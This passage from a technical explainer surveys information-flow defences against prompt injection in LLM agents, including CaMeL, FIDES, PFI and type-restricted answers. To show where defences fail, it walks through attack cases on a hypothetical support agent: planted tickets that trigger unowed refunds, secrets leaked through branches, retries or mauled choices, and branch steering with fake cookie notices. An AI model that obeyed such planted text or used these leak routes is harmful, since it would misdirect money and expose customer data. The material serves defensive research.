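The support agent could have the same flaw. Suppose the company wants it to give the total of a customer's last order in a reply on the public ticket, but only if that customer wrote the ticket. Let *s* be the total, and let *u* be the model's judgement of whether the customer wrote the ticket, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For an ordinary bug report from a stranger, *u* is 0 and the reply gives no total. But an attacker who writes a convincing enough ticket can change *u* to 1 and make the agent publish the customer's total.

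Robust declassification doesn't limit how much a program releases. If the company published every customer's total regardless of the ticket, the program would still be robust, because an active attacker would gain nothing by interfering. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore classify robustness as a "who" property, which needs a separate limit on what the program releases.

An attacker may also influence the output without breaking robustness. Kanniwadi and Myers discuss this program, in which both untrusted variables start at zero:

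`if s then p := u1 else p := 1 - u2`

A passive attacker sees 0 if *s* is true and 1 if it is false, and so already knows the secret. Changing *u1* or *u2* can't reveal anything more.

Robustness is too strict for some agents. In Dongol's example, a meeting assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks, so an attacker who sends a request learns more than one who stays silent. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent also has every leak it has. An injected instruction to send the calendar adds no new leak, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same calendar. But an injected instruction to include a password-reset code adds one, because no request would make the reference agent send that code.

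This comparison removes the need to write a release policy for each task, but it requires a plan fixed before the agent read anything untrusted. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, such as the support agent. The comparison also covers only leaks, so it wouldn't flag a fraudulent refund that revealed nothing.

### When endorsement leaks secrets

Robust declassification protects secrets by forbidding untrusted data from affecting their release. A password checker has to let an untrusted guess affect its answer, so languages that enforce robustness require the program to endorse the guess as trusted first. Until 2017, these languages placed no limit on how secret the endorsed data could be.

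Cecchetti and colleagues show how endorsing a password guess can let an attacker log in without knowing the password. Suppose the checker labels the guess as both untrusted and secret. Faulty or malicious code can then pass in the real password as the guess, because the rules allow one secret to be copied into another. The checker endorses the guess, compares the password with itself and reports a match.

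Their main example is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob, run by an auctioneer whom both trust. Each bid has a label that lets anyone read it only if Alice and Bob both agree. With invented amounts, the attack goes like this:

1. Alice submits a bid of 100.
2. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice can't change it alone, and sends it to both parties still sealed.
3. Bob adds 1 to Alice's sealed bid without reading it and submits the result, 101.
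4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid.
5. The auctioneer opens both bids, and Bob wins by 1.

The older rules permit every step, even though Bob wins by the smallest possible margin whatever Alice bids. The two bids are equally secret, so information may flow from one to the other, and both are trusted by the time the auctioneer opens them.

Cecchetti and colleagues' remedy, transparent endorsement, lets a program endorse data only if the person who supplied it could have read everything that went into it. Bob's bid fails this test because it contains information about Alice's bid, which he could not read. The auctioneer can instead give Alice's bid a label that only she can read, and Bob's a label that only he can read. Bob's trick would then move Alice's secret into data that Bob can read, which the ordinary flow rules forbid. The original labels made the auction less secure, even though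 they were stricter in that neither bidder alone could read either bid.

Mauling, a term from cryptography, means changing data as a function of something you can't read. With some encryption schemes, an attacker can turn an encrypted 100 into an encrypted 101 without decrypting it. A stranger can get a model to make a similar change. Suppose the support agent looks up the customer's order before it sets the ticket's component, and the stranger has written in the ticket that the component should be "billing" if the order exceeded $1,000 and "login" otherwise. The stranger can't read the order, but the agent's choice now reveals whether it exceeded $1,000. If an outgoing message has to pass only one of the two label checks, endorsing the choice is enough to let the agent publish it. Setting the component before the order enters the agent's history prevents this leak. Garby and colleagues'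 proof that endorsement can't leak secrets in their agent language addresses the same kind of attack.

Nonmalleable information flow protects against both manipulated releases and mauled endorsements. Kanniwadi and Myers define it and the older properties by comparing a real attacker with a weaker, imaginary one. The real attacker can read public data, overwrite untrusted data and maul it. A program has a property if, for every real attack, the weaker attacker can mount one that produces the same trusted outputs and leaks the same information.

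| Property | What the weaker attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Noninterference | Neither read nor change the program's data |
| Robust declassification | Read public data |
| Transparent endorsement | Replace untrusted data with values of its own |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Read public data and replace untrusted data with values of its own |

The auction fails the last test because an attacker who can't maul cannot bid exactly one more than Alice every time. This definition depends only on what a program does. The 2017 definition also depended on the endorsements themselves, so it would reject the auction code even if the auctioneer ignored both bids and always returned 0.

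Kanniwadi and Myers also proved that if a program in their small language passes their type checker, a real attacker can achieve no more than one who interacts with the program only where it endorses or declassifies data. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those lines. An LLM isn't a program in that language, so an agent's developers could apply this kind of guarantee only to the code around the model.

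### Certified procedures and Perl's patterns

These definitions limit an attacker's influence but don't provide a way to check that data deserves trust. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed a method based on business practice. They called data from outside "unconstrained" and data that the company relies on "constrained". Only certified programs, which they called transformation procedures, may change constrained data or create it from unconstrained data.

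A certified procedure that accepts outside data must, for every possible input, either convert it into a valid constrained item or reject it. A bank's procedure for deposit forms, for instance, has to handle negative amounts and nonexistent accounts as well as valid forms. Clark and Wilson also required each procedure to keep a log, and they didn't allow the person who certifies a procedure to run it. Certification is the difficult part, and a later variant, CW-lite, dropped the requirement to verify each procedure's behaviour formally.

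The scripting language Perl made endorsement much easier but checked it much less strictly. Its taint mode, which dates from at least 1989, marks data from outside the program, including command-line arguments and file contents, as tainted. It stops the program from using that data in operations such as running a system command. A programmer removes the mark by matching the data against a pattern and extracting the part that fits, which Perl then treats as clean.

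Perl's security documentation gives the pattern `^([-\@\w.]+)$`, which accepts only letters, digits and a few harmless punctuation marks. An attacker can't use these characters to add a second command. The pattern `(.+)` matches almost any text, but Perl treats the result as clean too, because it doesn't check whether a pattern excludes anything. The documentation warns programmers to be careful.

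Even a strict pattern checks only the form of the data, so a pattern for account numbers accepts the attacker's account number as well as the customer's. Perl also tracks tainted values but not the decisions based on them. If a script uses a tainted value to choose between the words "refund" and "refuse", the chosen word is untainted, even though the attacker may have controlled the choice. The context label is less precise, but it also covers the model's decisions.

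### A test for recovery mechanisms

This research suggests four questions to ask about any mechanism that restores a tainted session's privileges:

- Who decides to lower the label?
- What data does the decision rely on, and what exactly becomes trusted?
- At which point in the session does it happen, and what has the model read by then?
- Can an attacker influence the decision?

Asking a tainted model whether a ticket is harmless fails the last question. LOMAC's copying tool does better because only a trusted process can start it, but the administrator still has to judge correctly whether the file is safe.

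Dongol proved that if a monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores those tools, the agent satisfies relative security whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the point at which the model follows it is fixed in advance. As Dongol notes, a monitor that blocked every call would also satisfy relative security, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

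A harder case is a ticket that contains the number of the order to refund. Suppose the company writes a fixed program that extracts an eight-digit number from the ticket, checks that the order belongs to the customer the staff member named, and endorses the number. The developers decided in advance when to endorse a number, and the program relies on the number and the company's own records. But the ticket's author still chooses which of the customer's orders the number identifies. By Clark and Wilson's standard, the company should endorse the number only if a refund for any of those orders would be acceptable.

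Even then, only the number has become trusted. The rest of the ticket is still in the model's history, so a refund the model requests still fails the first check. Either the fixed program would have to issue the refund itself, or the company would have to keep the ticket out of the history of the model that requests the refund.

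## Can the planner avoid reading untrusted content at all?

The support agent can file a stranger's ticket correctly even if its planner never reads it. A second model can read the ticket and pick the component, while the planner refers to the ticket and the answer only by name. The planner's history then stays trusted, so the refund passes the integrity check and nobody has to lower a label. This works only if the planner can choose its next action without knowing the ticket's contents.

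### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only their names.

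Suppose the staff member asks the agent to file ticket 4821 and refund customer 77's last order:

1. The privileged model asks for the ticket. The controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1` and reports only that name.
2. The privileged model asks which component `$VAR1` concerns. The controller inserts the ticket's text into this question, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
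3. The privileged model tells the controller to set the component to `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model looks up customer 77's last order, which it may read because the order comes from the company's own database.
5. The privileged model issues the refund.

If the ticket contains a claim that a manager approved a larger refund, only the quarantined model reads it. That model might act on the claim and output "refund $5,000" instead of the name of a component. The controller would then try to file the ticket under a component called "refund $5,000", which doesn't exist.

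The quarantined model's answers have to stay hidden from the privileged model too, because a summary of the ticket can repeat an instruction planted in it. Willison allows an exception for answers from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can check before passing them on.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. Users can also cause this leak. In a continuing session, a staff member might read a summary of the ticket and paste part of it into the next request. The system would then treat the stranger's words as the user's own.

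### CaMeL's plan written as code

Keeping untrusted content away from the planner protects its choice of tools, but not the arguments it passes to them. Suppose the staff member asks for a refund to whoever wrote the ticket. The quarantined model must find the customer number in the ticket, and planted text can make it return a different one. The planner still requests one refund, as it should, but for the wrong customer.

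Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) pointed out this flaw. In its example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can plant text in the notes can have the document sent elsewhere. The paper's solution is to track where each value came from (Willison, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

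The system is called CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of Python, before the agent reads any data. For the support request, the program might be:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4821)
component = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Which component does this concern?", ticket)
set_component(4821, component)
order = last_order(customer=77)
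issue_refund(order.id, order.total)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so `component` carries the tag of the stranger's ticket. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes this policy as a Python function.

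The company could set a rule that allows a refund only if untrusted data played no part in choosing the order or the amount. The program above passes because the staff member supplied the customer number and the company's database supplied the rest. If the program instead takes the customer number from the ticket, the order and its total also carry the ticket's tag. The interpreter then blocks the refund or asks the staff member to approve it.

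CaMeL therefore doesn't need one label for the whole session. The refund can go ahead after the ticket has arrived, as long as nothing from the ticket affects the refund. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and also warns that users may tire of approval requests.

The split also has a privacy benefit. The planner receives only the user's request, so a company could use a cloud service for planning and keep the customer's order from the cloud provider by processing it with a smaller quarantined model on its own machines.

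### How FIDES hides and reveals data

CaMeL's planner must write its program before it sees any results. FIDES, an agent built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft in 2025, keeps the ordinary loop, in which the planner chooses one tool call at a time. FIDES hides a value only if showing it would raise the context label, whereas Willison's controller hides all untrusted content.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES applies a function called HIDE:

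1. It compares the result's label ℓ with the context label.
2. If ℓ ⋢ ℓ(context), it stores the value and its label under a new variable name, and puts only the name in the planner's history.
3. If ℓ ⊑ ℓ(context) and the result is a list or a record, it repeats the test on each item or field.
4. It leaves everything else visible.

Nothing visible can now raise the context label, so the label stays where it was.

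When the planner requests a tool call, a function called EXPAND replaces each variable name in the arguments with the stored value and its original label. The call and its arguments can therefore have different labels. For example, a policy for sending messages might require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allow the text to come from a web search.

Suppose the tracker in the support example labels a ticket's number and date as trusted and its text as untrusted. As in Costa and colleagues' experiments, FIDES hides only untrusted data here and relies on the policy checks to protect secret data.

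| Step | The planner's request | What enters its history | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | The staff member's request | (T, everyone) |
| 2 | Read ticket 4821 | The number, the date and `#ticket_0.text#` | (T, everyone) |
| 3 | Ask the quarantined model which component `#ticket_0.text#` concerns | `#answer_0#` | (T, everyone) |
| 4 | Set the component to `#answer_0#` | `#confirmation_0#` | (T, everyone) |
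| 5 | Look up customer 77's last order | The order | (T, support staff) |
| 6 | Refund the order | Confirmation of the refund | (T, support staff) |

The refund passes the integrity check because the call and its arguments all have the value T. The order at step 5 is trusted this time because a clean planner requested it.

The tool's confirmation at step 4 inherits the label of its untrusted argument, so FIDES hides the confirmation as well. The planner receives no information about which component the quarantined model chose or whether the tool accepted it.

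Applied strictly, HIDE would also hide the order, because "support staff" ranks above "everyone". The planner would then pass the order number and the amount as variables, and the context label would stay at (T, everyone).

The planner can read a variable with a tool called `inspect`, but this joins the variable's label into the context label. Once the context label is U, further untrusted results don't raise it, so HIDE no longer hides them and FIDES puts their full text in the history. Inspecting one ticket therefore leaves the session as tainted as in the plain loop.

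### Tasks that force the planner to look

Costa and colleagues divide tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent finds. Let *D* be the set of possible states of the data, and let ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete task *t* in state *d*. The task is data independent if

⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *d* in *D*.

A task is data independent if at least one sequence of tool calls, with its final reply, works in every state. Queries to the planning model don't count as actions, and a variable counts as the same argument whatever it contains. All other tasks are data dependent.

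| Request to the support agent | Class | What the planner must see |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the ticket into the team's chat | Data independent | Nothing from the ticket |
| File the ticket under the right component | Data independent, with help from the quarantined model | Nothing from the ticket |
| Refund the order if the ticket reports a double charge, otherwise ask for a receipt | Data dependent | A yes or no |
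| Do what the ticket asks | Data dependent | The ticket's instructions |

For the third request, FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, and the planner inspects only that answer. The answer is still untrusted, but FIDES can also label it by type, so a policy may accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.

CaMeL can include the condition in its program, as in `if double_charged: issue_refund(...)`. The planner doesn't have to see the result of the check, but the ticket still determines whether the refund happens. CaMeL's interpreter tracks conditions as well as arguments, so a strict policy would block this refund too.

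The fourth request doesn't fit a fixed plan, because the ticket itself determines which tools the agent needs. Garby and colleagues found that a planner may try to write one anyway. They ran CaMeL with its policy checks off on a task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. An attack that planted instructions in the file succeeded in two runs. The planner never read those instructions, but isolating it from them didn't help because its program let the attacker choose the tools.

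Fixed plans can also fail when nobody is attacking. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of debugging, where each error message determines what to try next. It argues that general-purpose agents need to change their plans as they go, and that doing so securely is still an open problem.

Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand. By their percentages, 26 tasks need no reading, 51 need only the quarantined model, and 20 are data dependent. The data-dependent share is 5% in the office workspace but 44% in banking, so the benefit of isolation depends heavily on the kind of work. CaMeL's failure on every AgentDyn task suggests that AgentDojo understates the problem.

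### Results from 2025 and later reruns

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, alongside the plain loop and a simpler agent that could pass variables but had no way to inspect or query them. These are the completion rates without attacks:

| Environment | Plain loop, with checks | Variables only, with checks | FIDES, with checks | FIDES, no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0% | 48.0% | 59.0% | 63.5% |
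| Travel | 73.0% | 44.0% | 41.0% | 50.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 56.3% | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 35.2% | 47.6% | 63.8% |

Policy checks cut the plain loop's average from 84% to 42%. With the checks on, FIDES averages 50%, so hiding data recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

Much of the remaining loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names and often failed to query the quarantined model. Even with the checks off, FIDES's task completion rate was 24 percentage points lower than the plain loop's. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, that gap shrank to 6 points, and with the checks on for both, FIDES beat the plain loop by 16 points. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably lose fewer tasks to such mistakes, but a better model can't remove the conflict in a data-dependent task.

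Some of the completed tasks also involved luck. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the description of each transaction but showed the amounts and dates. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description, so its context stayed trusted.

With the checks on, no attack genuinely succeeded against any of these agents. With them off, 152 attacks succeeded against the plain loop, 21 against FIDES and none against the variables-only agent. FIDES was vulnerable without the checks because its planner could inspect untrusted variables and then continue as before.

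The CaMeL paper claimed in 2025 that its approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's evaluation. In one, a file specified whom the agent should pay, an attack that CaMeL's designers consider outside its scope. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted this as a successful attack.

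Later tests by other groups found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than that claim suggests. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but when there were no attacks, it completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The adapter may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, but Garby and colleagues found a similarly low completion rate when they reran the banking tasks with the policy checks on.

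Garby and colleagues' reruns also help separate the effect of isolation from that of the policy checks. The researchers sorted 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack. In 97, the attack needs a tool call that the user's task would never include, so a plan written in advance should stop it. In the other 47, the attacker could exploit the plan as written. Across two models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 runs with CaMeL's policy checks off and in none of 588 with them on.

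By this measure, the checks block few attacks relative to their drawbacks. But these attacks are generic, and an attacker who knows how CaMeL works would target the tool-call arguments, as in the example of Bob's address.

### What FIDES proves

Costa and colleagues prove that their taint tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. A run satisfies explicit secrecy if repeating the same tool calls with different secrets, but the same public data, would produce the same public results. Formally, if *g* is the combined effect of the run's tool calls on the stored data, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must agree on all public data for any two starting states *d*₁ and *d*₂ that agree on all public data.

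The definition of explicit secrecy keeps the calls fixed, so it ignores anything an observer could infer from which calls the agent made. Suppose the planner has seen the customer's order and posts a public help article in reply to the ticket only if the order exceeded $1,000. The article contains nothing secret, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy, but anyone who knows the rule and sees the reply can tell that the order exceeded $1,000.

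Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would be too restrictive. Noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool that might change public data after calling one that might read secrets. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and does not cover leaks through side channels such as timing.

A stranger can't instruct the planner to follow such a rule as long as it has read no untrusted content, though the user's own request might create one. Garby and colleagues object that the guarantee is weakest when data can easily be turned into decisions, because an attacker can then extract secrets efficiently. Their language has a stronger guarantee that covers the choice of actions, but whether a program finishes can still leak information.

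### Two gaps in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL has no comparable proof, and its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues found two ways secrets can leak despite its tracking.

The first involves a branch that the program doesn't take. This version of their example uses the support agent's data:

```
small = True
large = True
if order.total > 1000: small = False
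if small: large = False
if large: post_reply("Thank you")
```

The total is secret, and `small` and `large` start out public. CaMeL raises a variable's label when the program changes the variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. But if the program skips the branch, the label stays the same.

| Line | If the total is $1,500 | If the total is $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | `small` becomes false and secret | The program skips the change, so `small` stays true and public |
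| 4 | The program skips the change, so `large` stays true and public | `large` becomes false but stays public |
| 5 | The agent posts the reply | The agent doesn't post the reply |

In both cases, `large` reveals whether the total exceeds $1,000, yet its label is public. CaMeL would have blocked a reply that depended directly on `order.total`. Security researchers have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. The standard remedy is to stop a program that tries to change public data inside a branch that depends on secret data. Garby and colleagues apply this remedy to the conversation history in their language.

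The second gap is in the code around the interpreter. If a program fails, CaMeL has the planner write another one. The loop that handles these retries is ordinary Python and doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. Many systems tolerate a single leak of this kind, but the loop can repeat it. If the order total is a whole number of dollars below $1,024, ten well-chosen attempts are enough to find it.

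An attacker would still need the planner to write the leaking code, and CaMeL's planner normally works only from the user's request. An attacker could influence the planner through error messages from failed attempts, because these can depend on untrusted data and the next attempt starts with a clean label. CaMeL censors these messages, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues also noticed that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into a piece of text.

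Their own agent avoids the loop by writing and repairing its program in a simulated world, where every tool response is safe to trust, and then running the finished program once on the real data. This means it can't repair errors that appear only in the real run.

### Newer systems and branch steering

Several projects extended these designs in 2026. *CaMeLoT* checks the plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. *SPA* applies planning in advance to agents that persist from one request to the next. Its quarantined model has no tools and no memory of the plan, and must return a single object in a format the planner chose. It can't ask questions, so it reports failure through that format where possible.

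*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner isn't allowed to see the screen, so it writes a plan with a branch for each situation that might arise, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model looks at the screen during the run, and its answers determine which branch the program follows.

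These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo plans. About half of each longer plan consists of fallbacks that a given run doesn't use.

The CaMeL version completed 28% of 109 tasks with its first plan, all of them tasks that an undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. It completed 57% when a task counted as completed if any of five plans succeeded, but this assumes that somebody can pick the right plan. On a real computer, a wrong plan might already have changed something. The CaMeL version used 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the FIDES version used about 30 times as many because it sends the planner the full history at every step.

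Foerster and colleagues left out the policy checks and showed that an attacker can then mislead the quarantined model into choosing a branch that the planner wrote for another situation. They call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. Because the plan includes a step to close cookie notices, the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm, but both defences failed against some attacks.

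Policy checks are hard to apply here because you can't tell from a click's coordinates what it will do. The support agent's refund tool is easier to protect, but an attacker can steer that agent's plans too. If the plan is to refund the order when the ticket's author reports a double charge, the author can trigger a refund by falsely reporting one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to teams of agents and has the same limit. Untrusted data never enters the instructions that one agent's planner receives from another. It can determine which of the planners' prewritten branches runs, but it can't add new ones.

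### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system, PFI, that lets the user decide when the planner may read untrusted text. PFI has a trusted agent that refers to untrusted data by names such as `#DATA0`, and an untrusted agent that reads the data. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the untrusted agent may use some tools, such as web search, with restricted access.

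PFI alerts the user when the trusted agent tries to pass untrusted data to a privileged tool, or when untrusted data would appear in the final answer. FIDES treats the second case as harmless. If the trusted agent needs to follow instructions in a document, it can ask to read them directly. The user sees the text and its source, and if they approve, PFI endorses the text and adds it to the trusted agent's history.

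Across four models from 2024, PFI completed 56% of AgentDojo tasks without a successful attack, compared with 28% for an ordinary agent. No attacks succeeded against PFI, but Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the user received an alert, so a user who approves without reading would get less protection. PFI raised 1.5 alerts per task, while an agent that asks before every call raised 4.1. PFI also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens than the ordinary agent.

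PFI's planners had the same trouble with variables as GPT-4o in FIDES. Of 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed but PFI didn't, 76% failed because the trusted agent misused a data name or asked the untrusted agent a poor question.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework includes a version of FIDES as an experimental feature for Python. By default, the framework replaces untrusted tool results with variable names. The planner can send a variable to a quarantined model, which answers one prompt without tools, and the framework labels the answer untrusted. Developers have to connect a model for this, or the call returns only placeholder text. The planner can also inspect a variable directly, and the framework records the inspection in an audit log.

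Developers can turn hiding off. The planner then reads the original text, which makes the agent easier to debug and avoids the extra model call, but the session becomes tainted as soon as an untrusted result arrives. Microsoft considers this acceptable if the developer only wants to keep untrusted data from influencing calls to sensitive tools, since the policy checks still apply.

Once untrusted content enters the planner's history, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that content. The framework then either blocks any tool not permitted in untrusted contexts or asks the user to approve the call. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation. It is considering labeling messages individually and lowering labels when the framework compacts a long history.

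## When can a short answer drawn from untrusted data be trusted?

The support agent's planner needs only a yes or no from the ticket to choose between refunding a double charge and asking for a receipt. That answer is too short to contain planted instructions, but under the ordinary rules it taints the planner's history as much as the full text would. Some systems relax the rules for such answers, on the grounds that an attacker can't do much with so little information. Whether that is safe depends on what the answer controls.

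### How FIDES restricts an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one. Constrained decoding rules out any token that couldn't lead to a valid answer. If the only valid answers are "yes" and "no", the model can't write "refund $5,000", whatever instructions the ticket contains. The ticket can still influence which valid answer the model gives.

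In FIDES, the planner chooses the format when it queries the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues then add the answer's type to its label, and order the types by how much information a value can carry:

boolean ⊑ enumeration ⊑ string.

A boolean is a yes or no, an enumeration is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is any text. The full label is a pair (ℓ, *μ*), where ℓ is the usual security label and *μ* is the type. The join treats the two parts separately:

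(ℓ₁, *μ*₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, *μ*₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, *μ*₁ ⊔ *μ*₂).

A yes drawn from the ticket has the label ((U, everyone), boolean), which a policy can accept for a consequential action.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting:

1. The quarantined model reports whether there is a request, as a yes or no.
2. The planner inspects that answer.
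3. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a structured record.
4. The planner passes the record to the calendar tool without reading it.

The relaxed policy lets one untrusted bit determine whether the agent creates an event. The date and the list of participants are untrusted too, and they carry much more than one bit. Unless the policy also checks these arguments, whoever wrote the email can choose whom the agent invites.

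Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version of FIDES they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. Their results therefore provide no evidence for or against type labels.

### The case for bounded answers

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the planner read four kinds of untrusted value: integers, decimals, booleans and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. They argue that none of these can contain an injected command. They built three agents on this principle, each for a task that requires the planner to know something about the untrusted text.

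| Agent | Untrusted text | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Product reviews | Scores from 0 to 10 for how favourable and how relevant the reviews are |
| Calendar | Emails from the person the user wants to meet | A list of proposed time slots |
| Bug fixing | A public bug report | The type of bug, the expected difficulty, and file and line numbers |

The planted text was meant to steer the shopping agent away from a product, extract private calendar entries, and make the bug-fixing agent create an unrelated file. None of these attacks succeeded against the protected agents.

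A short answer also makes the planner easier to test. If the planner sees only one of eight component names, the ticket's author can steer a given request in at most eight ways, and the developers can try all eight instead of only a sample of the possible tickets.

Limiting the answer to a list of allowed values works only if the list comes from a trusted source. Suppose the agent built its list from the titles of other public tickets. An attacker could file a ticket with an instruction as its title, then use a second ticket to make the quarantined model choose that title.

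### How short answers add up

A choice among *n* values carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a choice among eight components carries at most 3 bits. Twenty such answers carry up to 60 bits, enough to distinguish 2⁶⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, possibilities. There are 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, strings of 12 lower-case letters, so an attacker who controls all twenty answers can select any such string.

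This is an upper limit on what the attacker could convey. For an attack to work, they would also have to get the planner to decode the answers as text. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent this. Their test calendars have 63 one-hour slots a week, so each proposed time can carry almost 6 bits, and a list of ten about 60.

Their general scheme doesn't limit the size of integers, though. At two digits per letter, a 24-digit number can encode any 12-letter string. A planner probably wouldn't decode such a number unprompted, but limiting the size of integers would remove the doubt.

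FIDES's type labels don't record the number of answers either. By the definition of the join, boolean ⊔ boolean = boolean, so a history with twenty yes-or-no answers can have the same type as a history with one. A policy meant to let one untrusted bit through would let all twenty through. To enforce a limit, the program would need a separate counter that adds up the bits and blocks further answers once the total reaches a fixed maximum.

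### When one bit is too many

The number of bits measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how bad the worst one is. For the support agent, the number of possible outcomes can be a poor guide to how much harm the worst one would do. The component and order counts here are invented.

| What the agent asks about the ticket | Allowed answers | Bits | Worst result of a false answer |
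|---|---|---|---|
| Which component does it concern? | 8 | 3 | The wrong team gets the ticket |
| Which of the customer's four orders does it concern? | 4 | 2 | A refund for the wrong order |
| Should the agent approve the refund? | 2 | 1 | A refund that nobody is owed |

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but it can be the most dangerous kind when it decides whether an agent issues a refund. Constrained decoding doesn't help, because "yes" is a valid output whether or not it is true. An attacker can also repeat the attack with many false tickets. If each refund is $50, a hundred tickets cost the company $5,000.

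Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their threat model because a misleading input doesn't change the agent's task. Their zero attack success rate therefore covers injected tasks but not false answers. A fake review can still lead the quarantined model to score a good product 0, and a false bug report can lead the bug-fixing agent to edit working code. That agent also uses a quarantined model to choose the best of three repair plans. The choice carries less than two bits of information, but a manipulated model could still choose the worst plan.

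The shopping agent limits the damage by giving its planner the median score across all the reviews. One false review among twenty can barely move the median, so an attacker would have to write roughly half the reviews to control it.

The support agent has only one ticket to go on, but it can check the claim against the company's payment records. Suppose a fixed program looks up the payments whenever a ticket reports a double charge, and issues a refund only if the records confirm it. Under strict label rules, the refund would still depend on the ticket, because the ticket triggered the lookup. But the company could now reasonably endorse the answer, because a false yes would at worst cause an unnecessary lookup.

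### LLMbda's endorse rule

With type labels, each policy decides whether to accept an untrusted value. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run can't tell whether an accepted value was a harmless exception or a real leak. In their LLMbda calculus, every exception is an explicit `endorse` operation in the code, so a reviewer can find it.

The operation takes a target label and a value. It leaves the value unchanged and gives it a new label, which combines the target's integrity, the value's own confidentiality, and the interpreter's label for the decisions that led to this line. Write the interpreter's label as (*i*꜀, *S*꜀), the target's integrity as *i*ₜ, and the value's label as (*i*ᵥ, *S*ᵥ). The result has the label

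(*i*꜀ ⊔ *i*ₜ, *S*꜀ ∩ *S*ᵥ).

The value's old integrity *i*ᵥ has disappeared, which is the purpose of the operation. Its readers *S*ᵥ remain. These are three cases with the target T:

| Interpreter's label | Value's label before | Value's label after |
|---|---|---|
| (T, everyone) | (U, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| (T, everyone) | (U, support staff) | (T, support staff) |
| (U, everyone) | (U, everyone) | (U, everyone) |

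Endorsement has no effect in code that a model wrote in a tainted conversation, or on any line that the program reached because of untrusted data. This rule keeps attackers from deciding what the program trusts, much as robust declassification keeps them from influencing the release of secrets.

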